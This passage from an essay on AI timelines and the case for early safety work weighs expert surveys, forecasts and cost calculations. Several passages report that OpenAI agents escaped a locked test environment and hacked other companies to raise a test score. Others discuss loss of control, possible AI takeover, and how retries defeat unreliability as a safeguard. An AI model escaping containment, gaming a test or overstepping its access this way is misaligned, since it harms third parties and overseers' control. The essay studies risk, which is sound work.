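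Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, answered in his 2019 book *Human Compatible* that nobody was trying to move billions of people to Mars, whereas the world was already putting huge resources into making AI more capable. He thought a better comparison would be a plan to move everyone to Mars without considering what they would breathe, drink or eat there. He also wrote that if astronomers found an asteroid that would hit the Earth in 2069, people would not wait until 2068 to act, because they could not know in advance how long a solution would take.

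The asteroid example shows that a distant date is not enough by itself to justify waiting. It is a little too favorable to Russell's side, though, because astronomers could calculate the asteroid's path and everyone would agree that it was dangerous, and neither is true of general AI.

Ng's point about useful work was reasonable in 2015, when there was hardly anything to study. Researchers can now study systems that misbehave. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) reports that OpenAI's agents escaped a locked testing environment in July and hacked at least two other companies, trying to get a higher score on a cybersecurity test. A researcher can investigate why that happened without knowing when general AI will arrive.

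### What Etzioni asked

Oren Etzioni ran the AI research institute that Paul Allen had founded. In September 2016 he published an article in *MIT Technology Review* with the title *No, the Experts Don't Think Superintelligent AI Is a Threat to Humanity*. He had asked fellows of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence when they expected superintelligence, meaning an intellect much smarter than the best human brains in practically every field. Eighty replied:

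| Answer | Share |
|---|---|
| In the next 10 years | 0% |
| In 10 to 25 years | 7.5% |
| In more than 25 years | 67.5% |
| Never | 25% |

Etzioni added the last two rows together and concluded that, for 92.5% of the respondents, superintelligence was beyond the foreseeable horizon.

Allan Dafoe, a political scientist who studies AI, replied with Russell in the same magazine that November, in *Yes, We Are Worried About the Existential Risk of Artificial Intelligence*. They objected that Etzioni had drawn a conclusion about a threat from a question about a date. Their objection seems plainly right. Müller and Bostrom had asked their respondents about consequences as well as dates, and the answers implied about a one in three chance that machine intelligence would turn out badly or extremely badly for humanity.

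Etzioni's results are good evidence that few senior researchers in 2016 expected superintelligence by 2041. But each person could choose only one answer. A fellow who saw a 40% chance of superintelligence by 2041 would probably have chosen "more than 25 years", and so would one who saw no chance before 2400, though only the second would have much reason to be calm.

### Why the median is the wrong number

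Suppose a forecaster gives general AI a 10% chance of arriving in the next ten years, and her probability then rises evenly, by about 1.7 percentage points a year, to reach 50% in 2060. She would give it a 15% chance of arriving by the end of 2039. Her forecast is slightly later than the LEAP panel's, which works out at 20% by the same date.

Suppose also that adequate safeguards take fifteen years to put in place. They might include methods for checking what an AI system is trying to do, secure data centres and an international agreement. Fifteen years is a guess, but agreements can easily take that long. Chemists warned in 1974 that some refrigerants were destroying the ozone layer, and governments signed the Montreal Protocol in 1987. The treaty against the spread of nuclear weapons opened for signature 23 years after the first atomic bombs.

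| Work starts | Safeguards ready | Chance that AI arrives first | Chance that it arrives at least five years before them |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2026 | 2041 | 18% | 10% |
| 2031 | 2046 | 27% | 18% |
| 2036 | 2051 | 35% | 27% |

Even if work on safeguards starts today, there is a 10% chance that they will be ready at least five years after general AI arrives. That is far more likely than the fires homeowners insure against. The forecaster's median date of 2060 would leave 19 years to spare, but the median alone doesn't show the risk of an early arrival.

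Someone could decide to wait for clear signs of general AI instead of for a particular year. Suppose safeguards take fifteen years to build. If the signs come five years before general AI, the safeguards will be ten years late, whether it arrives in 2035 or 2095. If the signs come twenty years before, the safeguards can be ready in time. Under this policy, the median forecast date doesn't affect whether the safeguards are ready, which depends only on whether the signs come early enough to complete them.

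People have had long warning of some advances in AI and short warning of others. METR published its trend in task length in 2025, and anyone could have extended it. But the researchers who expected AI to take about thirty years to solve a famous mathematical problem had less than two years' notice. People also disagree about what counts as a clear sign, and some think the signs have already appeared. *"Window for action may close" if AI begins improving itself* (Olson, 2026) reports leading AI researchers' warning that people may lose the chance to act once this happens. If they are right, self-improvement would be the most convincing sign but may come too late to be useful.

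Some responses take much less than fifteen years, which favours waiting. According to Axios, OpenAI paused its model training after its agents broke into other companies. AI may also help people build safeguards more quickly. Neither point does much to support waiting if the missing safeguard is scientific understanding that nobody knows how to obtain.

### The case for waiting

Early work on AI safety may address the wrong kind of system. Much of the theoretical research in the 2000s and early 2010s concerned idealised agents that reason logically towards an explicit goal. Little of it applies directly to language models, which work very differently.

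Early rules can do harm for years after their purpose has disappeared. In February 2019 OpenAI withheld the full version of GPT-2 because it feared misuse, but released it that November after finding no strong evidence of misuse. A law that restricted models as capable as GPT-2 would now apply to a model that Karpathy's program can train for $73.

In his comparison with people in the year 1000, Hanson adds that later generations will have more knowledge and money. A fund that earns 5% a year after inflation would be more than 400 times as large by 2150, roughly his median date for human-level AI. On that schedule, spending the money now would be very wasteful. But if general AI arrives in 2036, the fund will have grown by only 63%, and its owners won't be able to recover the ten years they spent waiting.

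The knowledge available later comes partly from people who worked on the problem before it was urgent. In 2017 Paul Christiano, Jan Leike and colleagues published a method for training AI on people's judgements of which of two results they preferred. They tested it on simulated robots and Atari games, and OpenAI later used it to train ChatGPT. This early safety research transferred to a different kind of system, but it may also have sped up the race to build chatbots by making them more useful.

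Waiting may teach people very little if nobody does that work. *Is Recursive Self-Improvement Safe?* (2026) quotes Russell's statement in *Human Compatible* that researchers were only beginning to learn how to analyse even simple decision-making systems. The paper expresses doubt that they understand those systems much better now.

A rough calculation can include all these considerations. In the example, starting now instead of in 2036 lowers the chance that AI arrives before the safeguards from 35% to 18%, or by about one in six. Suppose there is only an even chance that early work will suit the system that eventually arrives, and that AI without safeguards leads to disaster one time in ten. The benefit of starting early is then

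1/6 × 1/2 × 1/10 = 1/120

Early work is therefore worth its cost if the disaster would cost at least 120 times as much. A research programme that costs $10 billion over the decade is worth it if the disaster would cost at least $1.2 trillion, about 1% of the world's annual output. Restrictions that lower world output by 1% a year for ten years are worth it only if the disaster would cost at least twelve years of world output.

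These inputs are invented. A sceptic who thinks disaster is a hundred times less likely should multiply both thresholds by a hundred, but the gap between research and restrictions would remain. Hanson's argument is convincing against expensive restrictions on systems nobody understands yet, but much weaker against a modest amount of research.

### How slowly inventions spread

In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), the Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor give a different reason for calm, which does not depend on slow research progress. They distinguish between inventing a better AI method, building useful products with it, and getting people and organisations to change how they work. They expect the last stage to take decades, especially in hospitals, courts and power companies, which adopt new tools cautiously because mistakes there are dangerous.

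People who expect AI to spread slowly cite electricity as their main precedent. Factories gained little by replacing a steam engine with an electric motor. The large gains came decades later, after owners had redesigned their buildings and trained their workers for electric power. If AI spreads in the same way, society will have time to find and fix problems as they appear.

Narayanan and Kapoor take misuse, accidents and the concentration of power seriously. They want governments to invest in resilience, such as better computer security, which would help however AI develops. They consider a catastrophe caused by an AI pursuing the wrong goals much more speculative. They also oppose restricting powerful models to a few trusted companies, because everyone would then depend on those companies' defences.

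Narayanan and Kapoor's account fits the economic record so far, in which AI has had little visible effect on total employment. It is less reassuring about dangers that can arise before AI is widely adopted. The agents that hacked other companies in July did so during a test, without customers having adopted them. Narayanan and Kapoor could fairly reply that tighter security would have prevented the hacking, and that security is the kind of ordinary remedy they recommend. But a company that automates its own AI research can skip most of the slow stages between invention and use, because it uses the AI it develops.

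In November 2025 Kapoor and Narayanan joined several of the forecasters behind *AI 2027* to write *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology*. Although their expectations differ greatly, both sides agreed that strong general AI would not be a normal technology if it were developed and deployed soon, and that nobody yet knows how to make AI reliably pursue the goals people intend. They also agreed on some precautions to take now, such as having governments watch for a secret, very rapid acceleration of AI research.

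### Whether bad software protects us

Lanier, who complained about brittle software, joked that a Windows crash would probably save humanity just as superintelligent robots were about to consume it. In his joke, the robots would then beg people to reboot them, even though they knew it would do no good.

Unreliability would protect people from a complicated takeover by a machine that could not correct its own errors, because a long plan can fail at any step. If such a machine succeeds at each step 95% of the time, its chance of completing 100 steps is 0.95¹⁰⁰, or about 0.6%. Raising the success rate to 99% per step increases that chance to about 37%.

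A machine's unreliability protects people much less if the machine can try again. An attack that works 5% of the time has a 92% chance of succeeding at least once in 50 independent attempts. Modern AI agents can also read an error message and change their approach, whereas the programs Lanier had in mind stopped when they hit an error.

People also depend on software, so its failures can hurt them even without the hostile robots in Lanier's joke. In July 2024 a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers. Airlines cancelled thousands of flights and hospitals postponed operations while staff restarted machines by hand, one at a time.

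The LEAP panel shares this concern. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* describes the panel's ninth survey, which ran from 19 May to 10 June 2026 and asked about an AI-driven event that kills at least 50 people or does $100 billion in damage. The median expert put the chance of one by 2050 at 62%, and the median superforecaster put it at 70%. Forecasters most often expected such an event to come from cyberattacks or from errors that AI introduces into critical infrastructure.

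Both groups gave even odds that such an event, if it happens by 2050, will happen by 2035. Multiplying the medians gives roughly a 31% chance by 2035 for the experts and 35% for the superforecasters. Such an event doesn't require general AI. An unreliable system connected to a power grid is enough to cause one, so slow progress in software quality makes this danger worse.

### How worry relates to dates in 2026

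LEAP also asked how the speed of AI progress affects the risk of a much larger catastrophe, in which AI causes the deaths of more than 10% of the world's population within five years. In the slow scenario, AI in 2030 is merely a capable assistant. In the rapid one, it can match or surpass the best people at both mental and physical tasks. The median expert gave these chances:

| Progress up to 2030 | Catastrophe by 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
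|---|---|---|---|
| Slow | 0.08% | 1% | 2% |
| Rapid | 1% | 5% | 10% |

This is better evidence than comparing optimists with pessimists, because the same people judged both scenarios. They judged the catastrophe about twelve times as likely by 2030 if progress is rapid, and five times as likely by 2100. So the date matters a great deal, but a slow start does not bring the risk near zero. A 2% chance of losing at least a tenth of about eight billion people is an expected loss of at least 16 million lives.

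Suppose a sceptic accepts these figures and is 80% sure of the slow scenario, with the rapid one as the only alternative. Her overall risk by 2100 is

0.80 × 2% + 0.20 × 10% = 3.6%

More than half of that comes from the scenario she considers unlikely. But the slow scenario describes AI only up to 2030. Experts may have expected general AI to arrive later in the century even in that scenario, so the 2% is not an estimate of the risk if general AI never arrives.

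The forecasters generally agreed that faster progress is more dangerous because it leaves governments and society less time to adapt. Some thought smaller disasters would prompt protective rules before anything killed a tenth of humanity, which is a version of the argument for waiting. The median expert gave a 50% chance that the United States, Britain or the European Union will block or limit the first public release of an AI system on safety grounds by 2030. Two days after the survey closed, the US government suspended foreigners' access to two Anthropic models. The suspension did not count toward the forecast because Anthropic had already released the models, but it showed that a government can restrict a product quickly.

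People who expect general AI very soon tend to worry about losing control of it. Christiano, who helped develop the training method behind ChatGPT, told Chivers that he saw "meaningful risk" of an irreversible loss of control in the very near term (*Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher’s human extinction warning*, 2026). Mowshowitz reports that by November Christiano thought AI might take over within six to 12 months and wanted a pause until safety research and security were much better.

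A survey of 111 national security practitioners and policymakers also found early forecasts alongside worry. Most expect systems like general AI within a few years, according to the Institute for Security and Technology's *What 111 National Security Practitioners and Policymakers Actually Think About Artificial Intelligence*. The institute's *Safety Takes a Back Seat* (2026) reports that a majority put the risk of an AI-caused catastrophe at or above the level they would tolerate for the sake of American leadership in AI. The Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on the dangers of AI, supported the survey, so it would be good for another sponsor to repeat it.

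Other researchers worry about AI without thinking much about general AI. A team at University College London asked more than 4,000 AI researchers in over 90 countries what worried them most. Responsible AI UK's *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?* reports that they were largely unconcerned about that threat. In a study that the University of Queensland (2026) announced in June, experts considered 24 categories of risk, including physical and financial harm and authoritarian takeover. They put the chance of catastrophe above 10% for five of them, even if people adopt pragmatic safeguards over the next five years. Neil Thompson, who had earlier measured the progress of algorithms with Sherry, said nobody would tolerate such risks in aviation or nuclear power.

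Step 5 applies only to dangers that depend on general AI. Fraud, surveillance and power grid failures can happen without it, so a late date for general AI is no reason to fear them less.

By autumn 2026, support for slowing AI development had spread well beyond safety campaigners. Sandle (2026) reports in *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* that more than half of the AI researchers in a survey favoured slowing or stopping development of the most advanced AI. The figure combines those who want a somewhat slower pace with those who want a complete halt, and neither position requires believing that general AI will arrive soon.

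AI companies' own employees had made a more limited request in July. *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a statement with 1,171 signatures at first and 1,386 in a later version, warns that AI progress could accelerate beyond people's ability to understand or control it. The signatories, who include the head of Anthropic and the chief scientist of OpenAI, ask the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for deliberately pacing automated AI research. Nolan (2026) explains in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* that these tools would make it possible to slow AI down if that became necessary.

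The signatories chose to sign, so their number is weak evidence of what the typical employee thinks. They may also overestimate how close their own companies are to automating research. But the statement does not call for a slowdown yet, which avoids most of the drawbacks that make early restrictions hard to justify. Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, signed but warned that bad implementation could make things worse. A sceptic whose median date for general AI is 2060 could reasonably sign the statement too, if she sees a 10% chance of it arriving in the next ten years and thinks the tools will take longer than that to build.
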